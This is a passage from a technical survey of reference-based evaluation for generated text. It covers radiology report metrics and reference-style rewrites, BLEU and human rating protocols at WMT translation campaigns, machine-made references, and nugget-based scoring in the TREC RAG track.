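| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

If a rewrite lowered all 36 scores by the same amount, the width would be zero. These figures therefore measure how unevenly the rewrites affected different systems and datasets, and exclude any shift shared by all the scores. Some rewrites also caused large overall shifts, moving average RadCliQ and RadGraph-F1 scores by 1.5 to 2 times the metric's usual spread.

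### When the ranking changes

Rewriting reports in a different style can change how systems rank if it affects their scores unevenly. One rewrite merged separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) into the single term "cardiomediastinal". On ReXGradient-160K, a dataset from 79 medical sites in the United States, this improved the RadCliQ score of the system MedVersa by 0.07 and worsened that of MedGemma-4B by 0.13. MedVersa uses the term in 59.6% of its reports on that dataset, compared with 0.7% for MedGemma-4B.

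The clearest reversal was between Libra and CheXOne on MIMIC-CXR. With the original references, Libra ranked first on RadCliQ and CheXOne third, a statistically significant difference. With references rewritten to condense the normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across the 12 types of rewrite, Libra was significantly behind CheXOne in six, level with it in four and significantly ahead in two. When a type of rewrite couldn't be applied to a report, the team kept the report's original score, which probably made these changes smaller.

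Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the four datasets give 144 comparisons. The team counted the comparisons in which the order reversed and the statistical verdict also changed, for example from a clear lead to a tie. For a typical rewrite, this happened in 7.6% of comparisons with RadGraph-F1, 7.0% with RadCliQ and 4.7% with RaTEScore. Seven of the nine metrics showed a noticeable number of these reversals. Rankings under the other two, CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1, also changed, but the statistical verdict rarely changed with them.

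Real radiologists' styles differ in several ways at once, so the team also combined rewrites. They imagined one radiologist who mentions few normal findings and describes whole organs, and another who lists everything in detail. Combined rewrites usually changed the rankings more than single ones did. Even with CRIMSON, 6.2% of the comparisons reversed when the references followed the first radiologist's style.

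The experiment may overstate the problem in some respects. Each rewrite put as much of a test set as possible into one style, while the reports in a real dataset come from many radiologists whose habits partly cancel out. One type of rewrite moved material between Findings and Impression, which affects scores more when only the Findings are scored. The team ran GREEN and CRIMSON with small open models, while Baharoon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for CRIMSON's main results. The team acknowledges that other judges might show different patterns.

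CheXbert-F1 is stable partly because it compares so little of a report. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected radiologists' error counts for 624 outputs from three systems. Outputs with more significant errors tended to have slightly higher CheXbert-F1 scores (Kendall's tau of 0.07) and lower GREEN scores (−0.18). But these figures pool different patients, and some X-rays are harder to describe than others. Among outputs for the same exam, CheXbert-F1 tracked missed findings well (−0.50).

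Schwartz and colleagues also compared only reports on the same X-ray, using ReXVal and counting false and missing findings as errors. Among pairs without ties, CheXbert-F1 gave the higher score to the report with fewer errors 59.3% of the time, GREEN 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%. CRIMSON has the strongest support among the metrics in these comparisons because it is both fairly stable and fairly accurate.

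### Different versions of one test set

Two studies can use MIMIC-CXR and still score their systems on different references. Papers report different sizes for the dataset's official test set. *A Medical Semantic-Assisted Transformer for Radiographic Report Generation* (2022) gives 3,269 test samples, and *Token Imbalance Adaptation for Radiology Report Generation* (2023) gives 5,159. The first paper's training, validation and test samples total the number of reports in MIMIC-CXR, while the second paper's total the number of images. If a study scores one output per image, an exam with three images counts three times.

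Studies that score the Findings section also have to leave out reports without one, and they end up with different numbers of reports. Xu and colleagues have 2,347 test reports with Findings, while Jeong and colleagues, who extracted the sections with a language model, have 2,882. An Impression is shorter than a Findings section and gives conclusions, so a system's score on one is a poor guide to how it would do on the other.

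Many references also mention changes since an earlier exam, which a system can't know if it sees only the current images. Scoring against these references can reward a system for inventing such comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) tested systems trained not to invent them. Against the original references, the untrained system had a BLEU-1 score (BLEU for single words) of 0.239, significantly higher than one trained system's 0.203. After the researchers edited mentions of earlier exams out of the references, the scores were 0.253 and 0.239, and the difference was no longer significant.

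Simple text processing can also change scores. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that converting the references to lowercase could change BLEU considerably, while METEOR and the disease-label scores stayed the same. With lowercase references, its system's BLEU-4 score was 0.135, 8.9% above the best earlier system's. Two competing papers didn't make clear whether they had used lowercase references, but the researchers inferred from printed examples that they probably had.

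Some studies also remove rare words. The 2022 paper removed words that occur fewer than five times, while the 2023 paper on token imbalance kept only words that occur more than ten times in the training reports. If the rare words are also removed from the references, a system isn't penalized for omitting them, even though some may name rare conditions.

### Different metrics with one name

A "CheXbert F1 score" may cover all 14 observations or only the five that researchers use most. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* adds that studies differ in whether they pool all the labels (micro-averaging) or compute F1 for each label and then average the scores (macro-averaging). Pooling gives common conditions more weight.

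Xu and colleagues scored the same outputs with several versions of the metrics. These are four of their six systems on the MIMIC-CXR Findings, with scores out of 100:

| System | CheXbert-F1, 5 labels | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Libra (7B) | 61.5 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| MAIRA-2 | 59.1 | 50.7 |
| CheXpert-Plus | 54.1 | 47.4 |

Libra scores highest with five labels, and CheXagent scores highest with 14. By contrast, changing the RadGraph-F1 version changed the scores but not the order of the six systems. CheXagent scored 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 under three versions that differ in how they match entities and relations. A reader could trust the ranking there, but would be badly misled by comparing 17.4 in one paper with 26.8 in another.

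Labelling software varies too. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports F1 scores from CheXbert and from a second labeller, which its researchers built because CheXbert performed unevenly on their data. Papers also report RadCliQ differently. Most use its reciprocal so that higher is better, but Jeong and colleagues reversed its sign because the reciprocal becomes unstable when the original score is close to zero.

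### Shared software and a shared leaderboard

Xu and colleagues developed RadEval, an open-source toolkit, to deal with these differences. It combines many of the metrics in one program, includes the outputs of several published systems, and provides tests of whether the difference between two systems could be due to chance. It still lacks some LLM-based metrics, partly because they depend on commercial models. Its benchmarks consist mainly of English chest X-ray reports from the United States.

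The ReXrank leaderboard also fixes the test data. *ReXrank* (Zhang, 2024) describes four datasets, one of them private, and eight metrics. The leaderboard ranks systems that write only the Findings separately from those that also write the Impression. In September 2026, the Findings-only ranking had 29 systems and the other had 9.

Both projects make scores easier to reproduce, but neither removes the influence of the radiologists' style. ReXrank's default metric is RadCliQ, and in Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a typical rewrite reversed the order of more pairs of systems under RadCliQ than under any other clinical metric. Everyone who follows ReXrank's rules can get the same ranking, but a different, equally valid set of references could change it.

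A shared test set may also be so easy that it doesn't separate good systems from useless ones. *RadMatch* (2026) compared ten systems with a fixed text that describes a normal chest, whatever the image shows. On IU X-ray, the fixed text had only 0.38 errors per report, and no system did significantly better. On CTRG-Chest, a dataset of CT scans, the fixed text ranked above every real system on the text-similarity metrics, but last on scores based on disease labels wherever the researchers computed them. Publishing the score of such a text next to the systems' scores would take almost no work and would reveal these problems. CRIMSON builds in this comparison by giving a report that mentions no abnormalities a score of 0, unless the reference has no abnormalities that count toward the score.

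### Several styles, or a hospital's own

For general comparisons, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each system against several equivalent references written in different realistic styles, and reporting how much the scores and rankings vary. A system doesn't need the same score in every style, but readers should know if it leads only when the references list every normal finding.

ReRef makes this practical because it doesn't require several radiologists to report on the same exam. However, all the versions come from one radiologist's interpretation. If that radiologist missed a nodule, every version omits it, and a system that reports the nodule loses points against all of them. The rewriting model, o3, may also introduce small errors, and other teams may be unable to reproduce its rewrites because it is proprietary. Jeong and colleagues released 120 of the checked pairs, all from MIMIC-CXR.

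Sometimes the style of the reference should affect the score. Jeong and colleagues argue that a hospital considering a system should use references that follow its own conventions, because following them can be part of what makes a report good. If the hospital's doctors expect a heading for each organ, a system that writes in continuous prose would make more work for them and should score lower. Testing detailed outputs also requires detailed references. With only "right lung nodule" in the reference, an evaluator can't check whether the system named the correct lobe.

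### Scoring from the image

Schwartz and colleagues' metric, RadRef, compares the system's output with the X-ray itself instead of a reference report. A hospital could therefore use it on a new draft before any radiologist has written a report, and it can detect a finding that both the system and the radiologist missed.

RadRef uses a list of 69 possible findings. For each one, a model that can read images (MedGemma-27B) answers two opposite questions: whether the finding is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two results reduces the effect of a model's tendency to answer yes. A second model describes the image five times without any prompting about particular findings, and if it mentions a finding often, the estimated probability can go up. A third model then marks whether the output asserts the finding, denies it or doesn't mention it. If *p* is the estimated probability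 that the finding is present, the output earns

- *p* − 3/4 for asserting it
- 1/4 − *p* for denying it
- 0 for not mentioning it

Suppose the image model gives pleural effusion a probability of 0.80, a widened mediastinum 0.36 and pneumothorax 0.02. A report gains 0.05 for asserting the effusion, loses 0.39 for asserting the widened mediastinum, and gains 0.23 for denying the pneumothorax. RadRef then gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the exam and to findings the image model is confident about. The final score is the report's total divided by roughly the highest total that any report on that X-ray could get.

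These figures come from one exam in the study, for which the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's output, which missed the effusion and asserted the widening, scored 0.04. The rule makes the metric depend on the image model. If a finding is present but the image model gives it a probability of only 0.6, an output that correctly reports it loses points.

On ReXVal, RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 61.8% of pairs. Among those pairs, it rated the report with fewer errors better 73.1% of the time, close to GREEN's 73.9%. With half credit for each tie, RadRef's agreement was 64.3%, which is 8.3 points below CRIMSON's, although the confidence interval for that gap includes zero.

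Schwartz and colleagues also asked two radiologists to mark the errors in 100 AI-generated reports and in the radiologist-written reports on the same exams. In comparisons of the two reports on each X-ray by number of missed findings, RadRef's tau with the radiologists was 0.295, and the radiologists' tau with each other was 0.386.

The results for false findings were much weaker. Among the 100 AI-generated reports, RadRef agreed with one radiologist in 50.1% of cases and the other in 51.9% on which of two reports had fewer false findings, about what guessing would achieve. A separate RadRef score that counts only assertions clearly contradicting the image model reached 53.4% and 61.7%. CRIMSON, which used the reference, reached 75.8% and 76.0%. RadRef also doesn't check which side a finding is on, how severe it is or whether it has changed since the last exam. So far, Schwartz and colleagues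 have tested it only on images from MIMIC-CXR, which the image models may have seen in training.

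## Machine translation: when the human reference is not the best translation

Radiology researchers seldom know how good their references are, but translation researchers can often find out from WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Each year the organizers choose new texts, teams translate them with their systems, and professional translators write references. Raters then score a sample of the translations, often including the human reference as if it came from another system.

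The 2025 campaign, WMT25, covered 30 language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report on 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36 of them, and the organizers added 24 language models and online translation services. Raters judged translations in about half of the language pairs.

### BLEU and the definition of a word

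BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002, counts the runs of one to four words that an output shares with the reference. For each length n, pₙ is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, over the whole test set. A run counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't gain by repeating "the". The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short outputs. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy parts. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. An output 10% shorter than the reference loses about a tenth of its score. Papers usually report BLEU multiplied by 100.

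The BLEU formula doesn't define what counts as a word, and BLEU programs, like ROUGE programs, split texts differently. Suppose the reference is "The state-of-the-art system failed yesterday" and the output is "The state-of-the-art system failed today". If the program treats "state-of-the-art" as one word, the output has five words. The four shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and BLEU is 66.9. If the program splits the phrase at the hyphens and counts each hyphen as a word, the output has eleven words. The shares are then 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, and BLEU is 89.3.

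The effect is much smaller over a whole test set, but it can still matter. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found that scores differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because papers split and normalized the references in their own ways. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimate that two systems' BLEU scores must differ by 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference. Text processing alone could account for more than half of such a gap.

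Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary, unsplit text, processes the outputs and references itself, and prints a string recording the settings. Lavie and colleagues give theirs as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`. This shows, among other settings, that they used one reference, counted differences in capitalization, split the text with the "13a" method and ran version 2.3.1 of the software. They used other splitting methods for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Evaluation programs in other fields could print similar strings.

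The string gives the number of references but not who wrote them. At WMT25, different sponsors paid for different language pairs, so several translation agencies wrote the references, and Kocmi and colleagues say this may account for some of the variation between languages. For Czech speech, the translators watched the video and corrected the automatic transcript before translating. Systems received the video and the uncorrected transcript, so a system that relied on the transcript could lose points for faithfully translating errors in the transcript.

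### How people rate translations

The simplest rating method is direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is quick, but the score doesn't show what was wrong with the translation.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires much more detail. The rater marks each stretch of text that contains an error, chooses a category such as "mistranslation" or "punctuation", and decides whether the error is minor or major. The usual scoring formula then adds 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a text that doesn't translate the source at all. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma therefore scores 7.1, and lower is better.

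Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. The rater marks errors as minor or major without choosing categories, then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. At WMT25, the guidelines described 33 as "flawed" and 66 as "good". MQM and ESA can rank the same translations differently, because under MQM five minor errors carry the same penalty as one major error, while an ESA rater can decide that the major error is worse.

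In a newer version, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), raters see several translations of the same document side by side. They mark the errors in each translation and score it in steps of 5, using written descriptions of five quality levels. A score of 45 to 60, for example, means that the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Raters can also change earlier scores, which helps if they notice a type of error only after seeing it in another translation.

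The choice of raters and protocol can change which system ranks first. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-evaluated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 campaign. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. Professional translators who could see the whole document rated them with MQM. Their ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowd-worker ranking and placed the human translations clearly ahead of the machine translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

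Zouhar and colleagues also found that rankings depend on the setup. They had professional translators rate ten Japanese translations of WMT25 texts, nine by machines and one by a person. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, rating time fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per segment (roughly a paragraph). The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, which is still large.

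The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. Several scores were close, so that change means little by itself. The disagreement with WMT25's own results is larger. WMT25's raters, who used ordinary ESA on a larger set of texts, put the human reference for this language pair alone in the top group. In the contrastive experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the human translation however many translations were on the screen. The raters, texts and protocol all differed, and any of them could explain the reversal.

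WMT adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 campaign, WMT26. WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and to limit the cost by sampling weaker systems less and less often as the ratings came in. In 2025, the organizers had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, typically 18 per language pair. Kocmi and colleagues reported the findings of the 2026 campaign under the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

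Dynamic sampling gives more ratings to the strongest systems, which are the hardest to tell apart. But it also means that systems are rated on different texts, so a plain average could favor a system with easier texts. Most translation research has no human ratings at all. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 translation papers from 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

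### Where the human references ranked

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024 to find where each human reference ranked among the systems. English–German had two references in both 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
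| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The change may be less sudden than it looks, because the language pairs and translators also changed. Only English–German appears in all three years, and there the best reference fell from first to sixth. The gaps in 2024 were also small. The best system led the better reference by 0.13 to 0.43 MQM points per segment, and even the largest gap is less than one minor error for every two segments.

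The share of a reference's segments with at least one error, which ranged from 18.6% to 86.7%, is a poor guide to its quality. The English–Chinese reference had errors in 86.2% of its segments and still ranked first, while the English–Spanish one had the lowest share and ranked eighth. Kim and colleagues point out that the range partly reflects how strict the raters were, since the two language pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors in the systems' translations. Three people rated each English–Chinese segment, compared with one for the other pairs, so an error was more likely to be marked. Many of the errors were minor, such as typos and punctuation.

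In the 2025 results, Kocmi and colleagues found human references in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. For English–Icelandic, the reference scored 20 ESA points above the best system. For English–Russian, it ranked between 9th and 11th of 19. The quality of human references relative to machine translations can therefore vary widely between language pairs, even within a single campaign.

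### What a faulty reference does to a metric

Kim and colleagues also tested how errors in a reference affect metric scores. They took human-edited translations of 705 English segments into German, Chinese and Korean, and introduced seven kinds of error, such as typos, untranslated words and added sentences. They then scored the same outputs against the original and the altered references. The metrics included chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and two neural models trained to predict human ratings, XCOMET and MetricX.

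Five of the seven kinds of reference error hardly changed the ranking of nine systems, reversing at most 2 of the 36 pairs. The exceptions were references in the wrong language, which mainly affected the trained metrics, and references with the wrong names, such as "Pablo Picasso's painting" instead of "Vicente Siso's painting". Wrong names reversed 6 to 8 pairs under chrF, 2 or 3 under XCOMET and 1 to 3 under MetricX. In the worst case for chrF, Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.56.

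Changing a name in the reference raised the outputs' chrF scores by 43 points on average, although the outputs should then have had less text in common with the reference. GPT-5.5, the language model that changed the names, may also have brought the rest of the reference's wording closer to the outputs. This would explain why references with fewer changed names raised the scores more. Until somebody checks this, the chrF figures are weak evidence about wrong names.

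The experiment also made the errors far more common than they are in practice. In the three WMT datasets with separate counts for name errors, these made up 2.6% to 14.7% of all errors in the references. Rankings would change much less if a test set had a few wrong names than if every reference had at least one.

Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors, using the two German references from 2024. They took 288 segments in which one reference had no marked errors and scored it against the other. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the other reference was also free of errors, and 52.2 where it wasn't. Its score from CometKiwi, a trained metric that uses no reference, was also lower in the second group. The segments with faulty references may have been harder to translate, so this comparison can't show how much the errors themselves lowered the chrF scores.

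### Why references still help

Lavie and colleagues found that references still helped automatic metrics, even though references can have errors and systems can beat them. They compared the metrics with WMT25's human ratings in the 14 language pairs that had references. The table shows how well some of the metrics agreed with the raters, first about which of two systems is better and then about which of two translations of the same segment is better. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

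| Metric | Uses the reference | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |

TASER uses OpenAI's o3 model to assess the translation, and YiSi-1 compares the meanings of words using vectors, much as BERTScore does. TASER and MetricX-25 offer the fairest test of whether a reference helps, because each has versions with and without one, and both did better with the reference. The three best metrics for single segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all use references. For comparing systems, however, GPT-4.1 without a reference tied for first with TASER-Ref. The claim that reference-based metrics agree best with people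 is therefore true for segments and for the overall average, but not for ranking systems.

These results are compatible with REBEAL's because a reference can be useful without being the best translation. It gives the metric a second, independent reading of the source, which can show, for example, which meaning of an ambiguous word fits. A reference that ranks sixth of 19 is still better than most of the systems, and it can help a metric detect bad translations. As with summaries, it is less useful for choosing between two systems that are both better than the reference.

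The average over 14 language pairs also hides large differences between them. Lavie and colleagues compared pairs in which the raters had put the reference alone in the top group with three in which it ranked low (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). In comparisons of systems, agreement with the raters was lower for those three pairs, by 0.15 for chrF and 0.16 for YiSi-1. For some LLM judges that don't use references, it was higher, by up to 0.20. Reference quality may not be the only reason, because the first group includes Icelandic and Estonian, which many language models handle less well than Russian, Chinese or German.

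Simple metrics also had an advantage that has little to do with references. Many teams now train their systems to score well on neural metrics, or generate several translations and submit the one that scores highest on such a metric. This makes neural metrics less reliable for evaluating those systems. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been optimized in these ways, the agreement of COMET-22, an older trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. They call the simple metrics' strong results surprising and say the results need more analysis.

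The results for Shy-hunyuan-MT show how far such training can mislead an automatic ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined metrics that use references with ones that don't, so that each kind would partly offset the other's weaknesses. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair, but it ranked considerably lower once people had rated the translations.

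WMT26 could not repeat the 2025 comparison in the same form. WMT said that any references for its 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that people had edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. An edited translation probably keeps some wording from the system that drafted it, which could raise that system's score on metrics that count shared words.

### References made from systems' outputs

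Ten of WMT26's language pairs had no human reference. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) made references for these pairs and six others from machine translations, an idea that dates back to at least 2007. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, which gave as many as 26 candidates per document. Three metrics that don't need a reference scored each candidate, and a program chose one. GPT-5.5 could then repair a poor choice, but its edited version replaced only 29 of the chosen translations.

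The first version of their program chose a translation that appeared to be in the wrong language for 154 documents, although 9 of these were correct Indonesian that the language detector had mistaken for Malay. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, and agreement between the candidates did not prevent the error, because several models could make the same mistake. The final version subtracts points from any candidate that seems to be in the wrong language, in proportion to the detector's confidence, which reduced the count from 154 to zero.

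The final program also scored the candidates with MetricX alone, because the other two metrics agreed less with WMT25's human ratings. Even MetricX gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in only 58.3% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

Kanojia and colleagues tested the finished references by ranking 30 systems with chrF and comparing the rankings with WMT26's human ratings. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, agreement with the ratings reached a tau of 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones. The machine-made references were therefore as good as the human ones for ranking systems, at least with chrF and in the six language pairs where a comparison was possible. Nobody has tested this for the ten pairs without human references, which include Kazakh and Belarusian, where choosing the wrong language was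 most common.

A good overall tau can also hide an advantage for one system. GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of the references, got the highest chrF score against them but came eighth in the human ratings. Human references can also give an advantage to a system that happens to write like the translator, but here GPT-5.5 was partly being compared with its own work.

The quality of the references also depended on which model had produced them. WMT26's raters scored the machine-made references alongside the participating systems. References the program had chosen from the leading general models scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems, while those from an open model specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems, and 24 points below on spoken texts. The texts in the two groups were about equally difficult, so the program had often rejected a better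 translation. Kanojia and colleagues publish the origin of every reference, so later studies can exclude references produced by a system they are evaluating.

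## Research reports: what facts a report must contain

Two good research reports on the same question may differ in their facts, not just in their wording as two good translations do, because each writer has to pick a few facts from a large number of documents. Evaluators therefore often score reports using nuggets, the separate facts that a good report should contain.

One long-running version of this method comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organized every year since 1992. TREC gives research teams the same questions and documents, and NIST's assessors judge what the teams' systems return. In 2003, TREC introduced nuggets for scoring answers to questions that ask for a definition. It brought them back in 2024 for its RAG track. (A track is one of TREC's yearly tasks. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation,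 in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds.)

### How nugget scoring works

The 2024 track used questions that people had typed into the search engine Bing, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". Systems had up to 400 words for each answer and could draw on 113 million passages from the web. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the scoring:

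1. An assessor reads passages that are relevant to the question and lists the facts that belong in a good answer.
2. The assessor marks a nugget as "vital" if an answer must contain it to be good, or as "okay" if it is worth including but not essential.
3. The assessor reads each answer and gives every nugget one of three verdicts: "support" if the answer fully contains it, "partial support" if it contains part of it, and "no support" if it doesn't contain it.

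The verdicts depend on meaning, so an answer can express a nugget in different words. The pyramid method weights a fact by how many people included it in their summaries, but here one assessor decides which facts are vital.

If an answer fully contains F of the V vital nuggets and partly contains P of them, then

strict score = F / V

lenient score = (F + 0.5 × P) / V

The same formulas work for all nuggets together, and a weighted version counts each "okay" nugget half as much as a "vital" one. The track's main measure is the strict score for vital nuggets.

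Pradeep and colleagues scored one GPT-4o answer in two ways. The question, about the Atlantic slave trade, was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". In the first, GPT-4o itself wrote 15 nuggets, marked nine as vital, and judged that the answer fully contained four of the nine and partly contained three. In the second, an assessor edited a GPT-4o draft into a list of 18 nuggets and marked six as vital. The assessor found only one of those six in the answer and gave no verdicts of "partial support", so the strict and lenient scores are the same.

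| Nuggets counted | GPT-4o's list, strict | GPT-4o's list, lenient | Assessor's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital only | 4/9 = 0.44 | 5.5/9 = 0.61 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| All | 6/15 = 0.40 | 9.5/15 = 0.63 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
| All, with okay nuggets at half weight | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7.5/12 = 0.63 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The lists differ partly because GPT-4o and the assessor rated importance differently. GPT-4o marked the exchange of slaves for firearms as vital and alliances with Europeans as okay, while the assessor did the reverse. They also judged matches differently. Both lists contain the nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts", word for word. The answer says that the rulers took captives to the coast and sold them there, but it doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o labeled the nugget "support", while the assessor labeled it "no support".

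A nugget score measures only recall, so an answer that contains every vital nugget and ten false statements still gets full marks. Pradeep and colleagues say they did not consider hallucinations in this score, because the track checks citations separately. The score also does not penalize length, as long as the answer stays within 400 words. Longer answers generally contained more vital nuggets, although systems with the same average length could score very differently.

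### Replacing the assessor with a model

An assessor took about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question from scratch, and about one hour to edit a model's draft. The track's organizers therefore built AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses a language model to write the nuggets and match them to answers. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o reads the relevant passages in batches and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no more than 12 words long. It then labels each nugget as vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. GPT-4o then compares each answer with up to ten nuggets at a time. In the fully automatic version, a model also decides which passages are relevant.

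Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested whether this ranks 45 systems in the same order as the assessors' work does. On 36 questions for which assessors had edited the nuggets and matched them by hand, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.887, which means they disagreed on the order of about 56 of the 990 pairs of systems. On 20 other questions, for which assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727, and the rankings disagreed on about 135 pairs.

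Part of that difference comes from the smaller number of questions. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited nuggets, tau fell from 0.887 to 0.826. They suggest the rest may arise because assessors who edit a model's draft stay close to it. If so, the 0.887 partly reflects the model's influence on the assessors, and the lower figure it was first compared with is a better test of whether a model can replace them.

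Agreement was much weaker on single questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each of the 36 questions, tau averaged 0.490, meaning about a quarter of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders if there were no ties. These disagreements mostly cancel out over many questions, so a developer can use AutoNuggetizer to compare systems over a large test set. But as Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge, it is a poor tool for finding out why a system failed on a particular question.

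Keeping the assessors' nuggets and automating only the matching raised the average for single questions from 0.490 to 0.662. This increase shows that the choice of facts caused a substantial part of the disagreement. The arrangement is also attractive because the assessor's work on a question doesn't grow with the number of systems.

The 0.662 is harder to interpret because the same assessor prepared and matched the nuggets for each question, and nobody repeated the work. A second assessor might have listed different facts or given different verdicts, so the model may agree with an assessor about as well as another person would, or much less well. Pradeep and colleagues mention this gap for the matching step, but it affects the nugget lists just as much.

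### The same reports under four versions of the rules

For 2025, the RAG track replaced the short questions with requests of several sentences. One asks about the effect of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment and training. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report scores for 22 such requests under several combinations of human and automatic work. These are the strict vital scores of two of the leading systems:

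| Who wrote the nuggets | Who matched them | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, with edits by assessors | Assessors | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Models, with edits by assessors | Model | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Models, from passages that assessors judged relevant | Model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Models, from passages that models judged relevant | Model | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The reports are the same in every row, yet the second system's score ranges from 0.37 to 0.53, and the two systems switch order twice. The systems are close, so the changes in order matter less than the changes in the scores. If one paper reported 0.50 using a model's verdicts and another reported 0.39 using assessors' verdicts, the first paper's system would seem better even if it was slightly worse.

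Assessors matched the nuggets for 20 systems, and the model, GPT-4.1, scored all 20 higher than the assessors did, by between 0.03 and 0.16. In 2024 the model, GPT-4o, gave lower scores than the assessors. It judged 27.2% of the nuggets that assessors had edited as "support", while the assessors judged 35.6% that way. GPT-4o used "partial support" much more often, which a strict score counts as zero. The model and the type of question both changed between the two years, so it isn't clear which change reversed the difference. Either way, a correction based on the 2024 judge would have made the next year's scores less accurate.

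The ranking of the 20 systems was more stable. Replacing the assessors' verdicts with the model's reverses the order of 14 of the 190 pairs, based on the scores Upadhyay and colleagues published, which are rounded to two decimals.

The track also reports a second score, on which the same reports look better. People and models divide each request into subtopics, such as athletes' pay or the influence of business. A report covers a subtopic if it fully contains at least one of its nuggets. When assessors matched the nuggets, Kun-Third contained 39% of the vital nuggets but covered 70% of the subtopics. Subtopic coverage might be the better measure for a reader who wants an overview, but not for one who needs the details.

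### Facts that count only with a citation

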